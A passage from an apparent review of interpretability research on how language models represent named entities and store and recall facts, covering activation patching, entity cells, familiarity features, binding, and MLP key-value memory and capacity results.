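where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the saved vector, $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the one it replaces, and $f$ is an optional conversion between layers or models. Vocabulary projection is a special case that moves the vector straight to the last layer.

Given vectors for "Diana, Princess of Wales" from layers 1 and 2 (counted from 1), Vicuna 13B describes a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it describes a title for queens, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates. For "Alexander the Great", it similarly describes Great Britain and the Great Depression before it describes Alexander. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of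 questions about named things. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over roughly the first five layers and were much worse for the least popular subjects.

However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the layers above the patch can still look up facts. If the vector at layer 6 held only the complete string "Diana, Princess of Wales", later layers could produce the same biography from it. So the method shows when a vector becomes sufficient to single out Diana, but not how the vector represents her. The same reservation applies when they use the method to extract a single attribute. They put a company's vector from GPT-J into a prompt about its CEO, and the model gave the right name 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for a linear probe. The comparison favors the patching method, which got credit if any target layer worked, while the probe could only choose among CEOs from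 its training examples.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured how often the vector at a name's last token is enough to reproduce the name exactly. For each layer, they trained one extra input vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name. This worked for up to 65% of names in the best models. In Phi-2, one of those models, the same procedure recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the result reflects something particular to names. A name's frequency in training text affected recovery more than its length did. The vector therefore often lacks the full name, but recall rarely needs a decodable name, as the section on storage explains.

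In their experiments, averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover, but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a linear map. The linear map worked best on the last token's vector alone.

Morand and colleagues also decoded vectors from "The City of Lights iconic landmark". In Phi-2, the vector at "Lights" decodes to "City of Lights" after layer 6 and to "Paris" after layer 26 (of 32, with the input vectors as layer 0). "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so this vector contains information beyond the prompt's words. However, this is a single example, and by layer 26 the model is also using this vector to prepare its prediction of the next word.

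### One name for two things, two names for one

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested the hard cases on about 160,000 English sentences and five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They put two copies of each sentence in the input and took the vector at the name's last token in the second copy, because the causal mask stops that token in the first copy from attending to the words after the name.

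They averaged each entity's vectors to find a centre, then used an F1 score to measure whether the vectors around that centre belonged to that entity and to no other. A perfect match scores 1. They summarised the results as the area under the curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly the average F1 over easy and hard names. For names with several possible referents, the models reached 0.8 to 0.9 on this summary measure. In Llama-2 7B, it rose from 0.38 for the input vectors to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the two Georgias had separated.

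Different names for one thing were harder, with scores from 0.66 to 0.8. Sakata and colleagues rated each set of names by average edit distance (the number of character changes that turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer). Scores fell noticeably once the average distance passed 0.8, though spelling should make no difference to a code for identity. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, had an F1 of only 0.5 in Llama-2 7B.

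The same weakness appears in the model's answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B where organisations have their headquarters and when they were founded, changing only the name in the prompt. For 20 organisations whose alternative names are similar, the most frequent answer accounted for 71% of responses on average, compared with 39% for 20 organisations whose names are very different. Part of this gap may arise because the model hasn't learned the unusual names, which are probably rare in the training text.

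The clusters are weaker evidence for identity than they look. Before scoring, Sakata and colleagues compressed the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The clusters therefore show that the distinction can be read from the vectors, but the model may not use those directions. The model has also already read the whole sentence, so a vector for the US state may be distinct only because it contains information from words like "Atlanta" or "governor". Similarly, two names for one basketball team would cluster if both vectors contained facts about basketball in the Basque Country.

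### Entity cells

A neuron that responds to one entity under all its names would be more direct evidence. (A neuron here is one of the MLP's patterns together with the vector it triggers.) In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons whose pattern matches a single entity. They call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person.

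Their method compares prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Let $a_k$ be a neuron's activation at the last token of the name in the $k$-th prompt. Yona and colleagues first standardise it with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 unrelated prompts. They then compute a stability score $S$ from the average $\bar{z}$ and the standard deviation $s_z$ of the standardised values:

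$$z_k = \frac{a_k-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,2}}{s_z}$$

(Both denominators also include a tiny constant, left out here, to prevent division by zero.) A neuron scores highly if its response to the name is strong and about the same in every prompt. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate cell.

For 200 popular entities from PopQA, 99% of the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B lie in layers 0 to 5 (of 28, counted from 0). Yona and colleagues stress that the architecture doesn't force this result, because the search covers every layer. However, the score favors early layers. There, the vector at "Trump" contains little information from "origin" or "role", so activations vary less between prompts and the score's denominator is small. This bias can't fully explain the result, since the same score selects deeper and more scattered neurons in several other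 models.

Using only two prompts per entity also makes the score fragile. A neuron with standardised activations of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, while one with activations of 10 and 12 responds far more strongly but scores 121. Some neurons may have been selected because their two activations happened to be close.

The interventions are therefore more important than the ranking. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. For the Obama cell, neuron 10941 in layer 2, the score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a filter that required a substantial loss for the matching entity without a general breakdown. They take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 removes the neuron's contribution and also adds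 three times the opposite vector, which could disrupt recall even if the model didn't need the neuron. Setting the factor to 0 would be a cleaner test of necessity.

In the second intervention, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities. Then they switched on the cell for Obama. They counted the intervention as successful if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions that the model got right with the real name present, this happened 63.3% of the time. It happened only 1.8% of the time when they either used the average vector alone or switched on a different entity's cell.

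Yona and colleagues chose the injection strength separately for each entity, taking the best of nine settings from 1 to 200, and they acknowledge that this may make the result optimistic. This selection can't account for most of the result. Even if each setting had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed only about 15% of the time. Another concern is that the high settings may push the activation far beyond anything the model produces on its own. The experiment does show that the vector one neuron writes can be enough for later layers to reach the right answer. That vector might identify Obama and leave later layers to find the facts, or it might already contain "Michelle" and "Hawaii". Injecting the neuron's vector while knocking out the MLPs above it would help distinguish these possibilities.

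### What one neuron responds to

If the cells track identity, different names for the same entity should lead to the same neuron. Yona and colleagues found that most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" lead to the same neuron, as do "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" written in several scripts. The last two cases are stronger evidence because the versions share few or no tokens. But the evidence covers only one entity for each kind of variation, and a neuron for the *word* "Paris" in every script would give the same result as one for the city. Testing "Paris Hilton" would have helped distinguish the two.

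The full list of cells in the paper's appendix contains contrary evidence. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron. So do two pairs of plainly different entities, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the city of Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each of the three pairs end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues read the activations at that word. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed the ablation filter with the same neuron, so suppressing it damages recall about both.

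The idea that these neurons detect the last word of a name doesn't explain every pair either. Mexico and New Mexico are the only other pair in the list with the same last word, and they have different neurons. The three pairs that share a neuron are also closely related in meaning, so the Madrid neuron could represent something like "connected with Madrid", which would make it an attribute. But a close relation in meaning isn't enough, since New York and New York City have separate neurons, as do Jesus and "Jesus in Islam". With so few pairs, the evidence fits neurons that respond to a mixture of name words and associations at least as well as neurons that each represent one entity's identity.

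The cells also don't carry over well to other models. The table shows how many of the same 200 entities passed the ablation filter in each model, and how many of those also passed the injection test. Here an entity passes the injection test if injecting its top five neurons restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly beats the controls.

| Model | Passed ablation filter | Also passed injection |
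|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Among cells that pass the filter, OLMo's pass the injection test about as often as Qwen's, but suppressing one of OLMo's also harms recall about the control entity. In the four models outside the Qwen family, variants of an entity's name lead to the same neuron only 30 to 50% of the time. Instruction tuning barely changes which neuron ranks highest for an entity, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top neuron as its base model for 190 of the 200 entities. The newer Qwen3-8B also has candidate cells in its early layers, but their effects are weaker.

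Yona and colleagues conclude that entity cells are reproducible but depend on the model. Other models may well spread the same information over many neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues found for compounds such as "social security", and a search for single neurons would then miss it. On present evidence, models do more than store strings: they bring common variants of a name together and use context to tell namesakes apart. But the words of the name still affect the result in ways they shouldn't if the model were representing an identity, and none of these experiments fully separates an identity from a bundle of attributes.

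### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can also register that a name is familiar without identifying its bearer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with *sparse autoencoders*. These are small networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

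Each direction $d_j$ is a *feature*, and $a_j(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. For every feature, they calculated the fraction of known entities that activated it minus the fraction of unknown ones, and the reverse. To find general features, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. The highest-scoring features are in the middle of the network, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores level off around layer 9 of 26. One feature is active on unrecognised names such as "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men", while another is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

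These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction at the name and at the tokens that close the user's question, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers had found both features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so the later training apparently used a signal that already existed.

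The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowers their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction raises it. This could plausibly explain why a model gives a wrong answer or none when the facts are present, since the heads barely read from the vector that contains them. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the natural signal may have less influence than these experiments suggest.

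Refusal seems to be the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Features associated with "can't answer" activate for any user question, and features for familiar entities suppress these "can't answer" features. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds with an apology when asked about the made-up Michael Batkin. Artificially activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt makes the model name a sport more or less at random. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to cause a refusal, which suggests that the circuit has other parts.

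This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough turned the answer into a refusal. Recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether the weights store a given fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that could predict, just before the answer begins, whether it will be wrong. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

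### Facts stated in the prompt

The facts discussed so far come from the model's weights. But if a prompt says "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the weights hold nothing about this Alice, and the model only has to keep each trait attached to the right person, which is called *binding*. This matters for research on recall because a model that has just read "Apple bought Beats Music" can copy the answer instead of recalling it. When Morand and colleagues gave Phi-2 access to the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names, compared with 64% without it. Blocking all attention to the earlier text should remove a copied answer but leave a recalled one intact.

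*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt about how models bind entities to their attributes. When a model processes "Alice prepares food", it adds a tag vector from "Alice" to the vector at "food", and it can later find "food" by searching for that tag. The tag only has to differ from those of other people in the text, such as Bob, so it doesn't need to encode who Alice is.

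Bogdan and Lindsey studied how a model represents people as the text moves from one to the next. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits that the description implied without naming. They then trained probes on vectors from layer 45 (of 64) to recover the traits of all the characters so far. A single set of probe weights got 29.7% right, and two sets got 47.0%. The second set helps because the model keeps an earlier character's trait in a second "slot". If Bob is described after Alice, the vectors in his description represent his trait in one set of directions and hers in another, nearly unrelated set.

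The model uses the second slot only for some purposes. If the question is who came after Alice, replacing the vectors in Bob's sentence changes the answer. If the question is whether anyone is tall, replacing the vectors in Alice's sentence changes the answer, but replacing those in Bob's has almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. Likewise, for "What is the tall character's name?", only replacing the vectors in that character's own sentence matters. So information can be readable at a position without affecting the answer, even when the fact was stated a few words earlier.

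Models can make errors when the grammar forces two bindings onto one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". In tests where a second sentence swapped the roles and changed "food" to "drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepared or consumed which item. Most models got almost everything right when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, mostly succeeded even with the shared word. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models may have learned to store both bindings at "food", or to store one of them at the full stop after it.

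## How early MLP layers add facts to the entity's representation

Even if the vector at "Music" identifies the company, the model still has to link the company to Apple, streaming and anything else the prompt might ask about. In the standard account, MLPs, mainly in the early layers, add these attributes to that same vector, a step called *enrichment*.

### Keys and values

The usual explanation of how an MLP could do this comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the MLP's output as a weighted sum (leaving out constant terms):

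$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $k_i$ is the pattern of neuron $i$, called its *key*, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron adds, called its *value*. The function $f$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The formula is almost identical to that of a neural memory, an older design that compares a query with stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The only difference is that a neural memory's weights add up to 1.

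To see how one neuron could hold a fact, suppose the residual stream has only four directions, standing for "Beats", "Music", "Apple" and "streaming". After attention copies "Beats" to the position of "Music", the vector there is $x = (1,1,0,0)$. A neuron has the key $(1,1,0,0)$, the value $(0,0,2,1)$ and a constant of −1, which makes it a logical AND of the two words. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, so it adds its whole value and the vector becomes $(1,1,2,1)$, which now contains the owner and the line of business. In "Roxy Music" the "Beats" component is missing, so the activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1) = 0$ and the neuron adds nothing.

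Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes two operations in such a neuron. The first matrix combines features already in the input, and the second recalls something the input didn't contain. Beckmann points out that even if a feature like "is Beats Music" is a direction spread across many neurons, the second matrix still maps that direction to a definite output, so the weights can encode the association without a dedicated neuron.

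The formula fits every MLP, including one that stores no facts, so we have to examine a trained model to learn what its keys and values contain. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 (counted from 1), the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word ("substitutes"), while more keys in the higher layers responded to topics such as television shows.

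To interpret the values, they applied the output matrix to each one and checked whether the top-scoring word was the word that followed the key's best-matching text. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the chance rate of 0.0004%.

This is weak support for enrichment because enrichment concerns the early layers, where the values were unreadable. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggest that those layers may encode information differently. The test also compares values with the next word, and the word after "Beats Music" is rarely "Apple". Single neurons usually didn't determine a layer's output either. A typical text activated 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. Researchers still find the neuron a useful unit, as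 in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Counting attributes at the end of a name

In their 2023 paper on recall, Geva and colleagues measured enrichment directly in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), again counting from 1. They apply vocabulary projection to the vector at the last subject token, take the 50 highest-scoring tokens and count how many are related to the subject. Human judgements of relatedness tend to disagree, so they use Wikipedia instead. For each subject $s$, a search algorithm retrieves 100 paragraphs, and they keep those that contain the exact name in the text or in a title, a little over 50 on average. After they remove duplicates, common words and very short tokens, a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of about 1,100 tokens remains. The *attributes rate* is

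$$\frac{|\,T_{50} \cap \mathcal{A}_s\,|}{50}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the set of 50 top tokens.

The rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the last position. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 25 include "Jr", "Clarence" and "Architects". By layer 35 they include "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers", and by layer 40 they also include "retired".

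The input vectors for a name's tokens contain little of this information. Geva and colleagues computed the rate for each of these vectors, and the highest rate within each name averaged 19.3% for GPT-2 XL and 28.6% for GPT-J. When they averaged a name's input vectors instead, the rates were only 4.1% and 11.5%. Some single tokens, such as "iPod", are informative without any processing, but the layers must add most of the attributes.

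To find out which part of the layers adds these attributes, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The pattern was similar in GPT-J.

They also examined which neurons contributed most to the early MLPs' outputs. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 adds a vector whose top tokens include "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Beats Music, a neuron in layer 20 promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". These examples are hand-picked, and the first looks more like a topic than a fact, since the same vector would suit any classical musician.

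### Objections to the measurement

Because vocabulary projection is less accurate in early layers, the rising rate could partly reflect facts that were present all along and only gradually became readable. Geva and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low for the input vectors and keeps rising in the last few layers, where projection works better. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle when the facts were added. If "NHL" shows up at layer 35, an MLP may have added it at layer 8 in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode. The removal experiment is less affected by this problem because the researchers intervene in early layers but measure the result at layer 40.

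The Wikipedia sets cause a different problem because words such as "career" and "National" appear in articles about thousands of subjects. A rate near 50% is clearly not chance, since a set contains about 1,100 of 50,000 vocabulary entries and 50 random tokens would score around 2%. But a harder baseline would score Messier's top tokens against another hockey player's word set, which would show how much of the rate is specific to Messier. Word overlap also ignores whether a statement is true. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", and any of these would count if it occurred somewhere in the retrieved paragraphs. The rate is best understood as measuring how much related vocabulary the vector promotes.

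Removing ten MLPs at once is also a crude intervention. It gives later layers a vector unlike any in training, and Lad and colleagues found that deleting just the first layer wrecks a model's output. The comparison with attention partly addresses this concern, because removing ten layers of attention is just as crude but does much less damage. Geva and colleagues also report similar trends when they measure the rate at other layers. But removing the early MLPs might stop the model from assembling the name "Mark Messier", in which case the attributes rate would collapse even if those MLPs held no facts about hockey.

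### Athletes and their sports

A narrower study gets around most of these problems. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked how Pythia 2.8B completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, all of whom the model assigned to the right sport with a probability above 50%. Their question has one right answer, and they stripped the model down until little more than the lookup was left. (The layer numbers in their work start at 0.)

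They began by building a linear classifier for the three sports from the model's own weights. One attention head in layer 16 reads the end of the athlete's name and raises the score of the correct sport, so they multiplied that head's matrix by the output matrix to get the classifier. When it replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier was already right about 90% of the time when applied after layer 6.

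They then deleted the text before the name. This made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt has hinted at sports. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages also did little harm. With both changes, the classifier still got 85% right after layer 6, and up to 94% at a later layer.

For athletes with two-token names, the first two layers add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport. The reduced model of five MLPs gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes.

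This experiment is better evidence for enrichment than the attributes rate. It shows that five early MLPs are sufficient to produce the fact in a form that a later attention head can use, and it doesn't rely on vocabulary projection in early layers. But it is much narrower, covering a single relation with three possible answers. The boundary at layer 6 is also somewhat arbitrary. The team could have picked almost any layer from 4 to 15, since accuracy kept improving as they included more layers.

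The result also makes it harder to separate assembling a name from adding facts about the person, since the same MLPs may well do both. At the start of layer 2, the vector is a sum of two names, and by the end of layer 6 it contains the person's sport. In the Pythia models that Busigin and Pinter tested, two-piece words came close to their whole-word form after layer 3, which is within this range.

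### The search for readable neurons

The Google DeepMind team tried to explain how the roughly 50,000 neurons in these five MLPs do the lookup. They report that they mostly failed, but their attempts rule out some simple explanations.

The simplest hypothesis was that each relevant neuron works like the one in the Beats Music example, recognising a combination of first name and surname and writing every known fact about that athlete. If so, the five MLPs should work in parallel, without using each other's results. But when Google DeepMind cut the paths between them, performance dropped, especially for paths that start at layer 2. Under this hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about one person. The team removed one neuron at a time and recorded the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only moderate correlation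 was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

A further test asked where the AND takes place. Let $E$ be a neuron's average activation, $A$ the condition that the first name is Michael, and $B$ the condition that the surname is Jordan. The *non-linear excess* is

$$E(A,B) - E(\lnot A,B) - E(A,\lnot B) + E(\lnot A,\lnot B)$$

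A neuron that responds only to the full name has an excess of $1-0-0+0 = 1$. One that adds up separate responses to the two names has an excess of 0, and one that responds to either name has an excess of −1. For the neurons that feed the layer 16 head, the median share of the excess that arose in their own activation function was about 23%. It would have been 100% if these neurons computed the AND themselves. Most of the excess was already in their input, so earlier MLPs had begun to combine the names.

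The team's second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, explains why the model might need such an intermediate step. Suppose that a neuron should fire for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. As long as the input is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, any linear score $s$ satisfies

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

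If both scores on the left are above the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron also fires for somebody who doesn't play basketball. The first few MLPs might therefore hash each name into a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, and later MLPs could then match these vectors to sports.

The pure form of this hypothesis is also wrong. Scrambling doesn't depend on who the athletes are, so a probe for the sport should perform at chance until the lookup begins and then improve abruptly. Accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, starting in layer 1. However, the MLPs do break up the additive structure. On a scale where 0% means the equation above still holds and 100% means none of the additive structure remains, most MLP outputs reached 60 to 70%.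 Some mixture of scrambling and lookup fits these findings, though the team concedes that this weaker hypothesis is very hard to refute.

They did find one fairly interpretable neuron. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds more to baseball players than to the other athletes and separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify a baseball signal that is already there. It also fires on "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". Because the neuron responds to a sport rather than a particular athlete, it doesn't explain how the model gets from one name to one fact. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B come closer to explaining this, which suggests that models may differ in how interpretable their lookups are.

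### Why a lookup may have no simpler description

Google DeepMind argues that the search may have failed because there was little to find. It distinguishes learning a rule from memorising a table. Someone who learns to recognise handwritten digits can use the same edges and loops to recognise new ones, but knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is.

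Interpretability researchers usually explain a network by finding meaningful intermediate quantities, such as "there is a vertical edge here". A quantity like this helps with the task only if many examples share it and it is related to the answer. It would then also help with new examples, so the task would not be pure memorisation. The neurons in a pure lookup can still be described exactly, for example as "3 for LeBron James, plus 1 for Aaron Judge", and so on through all the athletes, but this description only repeats the lookup table.

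Counting the possible tables leads to the same conclusion. If each of 1,500 athletes were randomly assigned one of three equally likely sports, there would be $3^{1500}$ possible tables. Specifying one takes $1500 \times \log_2 3$, or about 2,400 bits, and no encoding can use fewer on average.

Real facts are less random than this. The team found that the surname's input vector alone predicts the sport better than uninformed guessing, and the cultural origin of a name may also offer hints. One fact can also help predict another. For example, someone born in Italy probably speaks Italian. The team compares these patterns to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. A model can have meaningful intermediate steps for the regular part, so the argument applies only to the exceptions.

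It also applies only to the facts, not to the method of storing them. A method can have a short description, such as "scramble the names, then match them against a list", even if the list is long. The team did look for this kind of structure, but they say each hypothesis they refuted had many close variants that were harder to test.

### How many facts the weights can hold

If facts are mostly incompressible, the number of bits in a model's weights limits how many it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close models come to that limit. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Since the attributes were drawn at random, they could calculate how much information each person's attributes contained. A birth date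 was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. The six attributes and a pronoun came to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

After seeing every fact 1,000 times, models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, one invented person takes up about 24 parameters. With only 100 exposures per fact, models stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

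Models trained on ordinary web text will fall short of this. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact. When each useful passage started with a special token, similar to a web domain name, capacity dropped only by a factor of 2.

Other estimates differ somewhat. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter in 2025 by measuring memorisation separately from generalisation. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

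None of these figures show that the facts are in the MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without MLP layers, and with 1,000 exposures these came close to 2 bits per parameter too. Attention weights can evidently store facts when a model has no MLPs. Finding out whether they also do so in a model with MLPs requires experiments on that model.

### Building a fact-storing MLP

Researchers can also study storage by writing the weights of a fact-storing MLP by hand. Using one neuron per fact, as in the Beats Music example, would be wasteful. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 5,120 parameters, 2,560 each for its key and its value. Choosing one answer from 50,000 equally likely tokens takes about 16 bits, which should need only 8 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Even a neuron that wrote ten facts about its entity would use more than 60 times as many parameters as necessary.

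Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, define storage precisely. Let $k_i$ be the vector for entity $i$, $v_j$ the vector for answer $j$, and $f(i)$ the right answer for entity $i$. An MLP $g$ stores the table if, for every entity and every wrong answer $j$,

$$g(k_i) \cdot v_{f(i)} > g(k_i) \cdot v_j$$

so that the right answer always gets the highest score. The minimum size follows from counting. With $F$ entities and $V$ possible answers there are $V^F$ tables, while $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each have $2^{bW}$ settings. Every table needs a setting of its own, so $W$ must be at least $F \log_2 V / b$. Their own construction compresses the answer vectors, has the first part of the MLP map each entity to its compressed answer, and expands the result with a linear layer.

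Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. They start from the *Hebbian memory*, a classic design that stores facts by adding one matrix per fact, $W = \sum_j v_{f(j)} k_j^\top$. Given the vector for entity $i$, it returns

$$W k_i = v_{f(i)}\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_{f(j)}\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is cross-talk from entities with similar vectors. To reduce the cross-talk, they square the similarities, so that an overlap of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. A gated MLP, the type in most current language models, can do this approximately because it multiplies two projections of its input together:

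$$g(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. $A$ and $G$ are random, and $B$ is a sum with one term per fact, so the recipe needs no training.

Squaring also deals with the Michael Duncan problem. Suppose that each full name is again the sum of two vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and that the memory stores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players. With plain similarities, "Michael Jordan" scores $2+0 = 2$ for basketball, and "Michael Duncan" also scores $1+1 = 2$, because it shares one name with each player. With squared similarities, the scores are $4+0 = 4$ and $1+1 = 2$, so a threshold can tell them apart.

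How much fits depends on the *decoding margin*, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the closest wrong one. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the smallest margin $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\gamma \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The margin stays positive if $md$ grows in proportion to $F \log F$. Since the number of parameters is proportional to $md$, the construction grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum. Vectors in real models cluster together, which increases the cost.

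Inside a transformer, a barely positive margin isn't enough, because attention mixes in traces of other words and never delivers exactly the stored vector. Garcia and colleagues put trained fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer that had to find one relevant token among irrelevant ones. The model could use the facts reliably only once the margin was well above zero.

Trained MLPs still do better than any of these constructions. The best version in *MLPs are Hebbians*, which fits its matrices to the data instead of choosing them at random, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory of its inputs and outputs, with a suitably adjusted measure of similarity. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the proof applies equally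 to an untrained MLP with random weights and so can't show that trained models store facts this way. The construction also puts the whole table into one MLP in a one-layer transformer, whereas the lookup in Pythia 2.8B uses five MLPs that depend on each other's results.

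## How attention picks out the attribute the prompt asks for

By the middle layers, the vector at "Music" may contain information about Apple, streaming and many other attributes of the company, but the model predicts the next word from the vector at "by". The model therefore has to move the requested attribute from the vector at "Music" to the vector at "by", a step called extraction.

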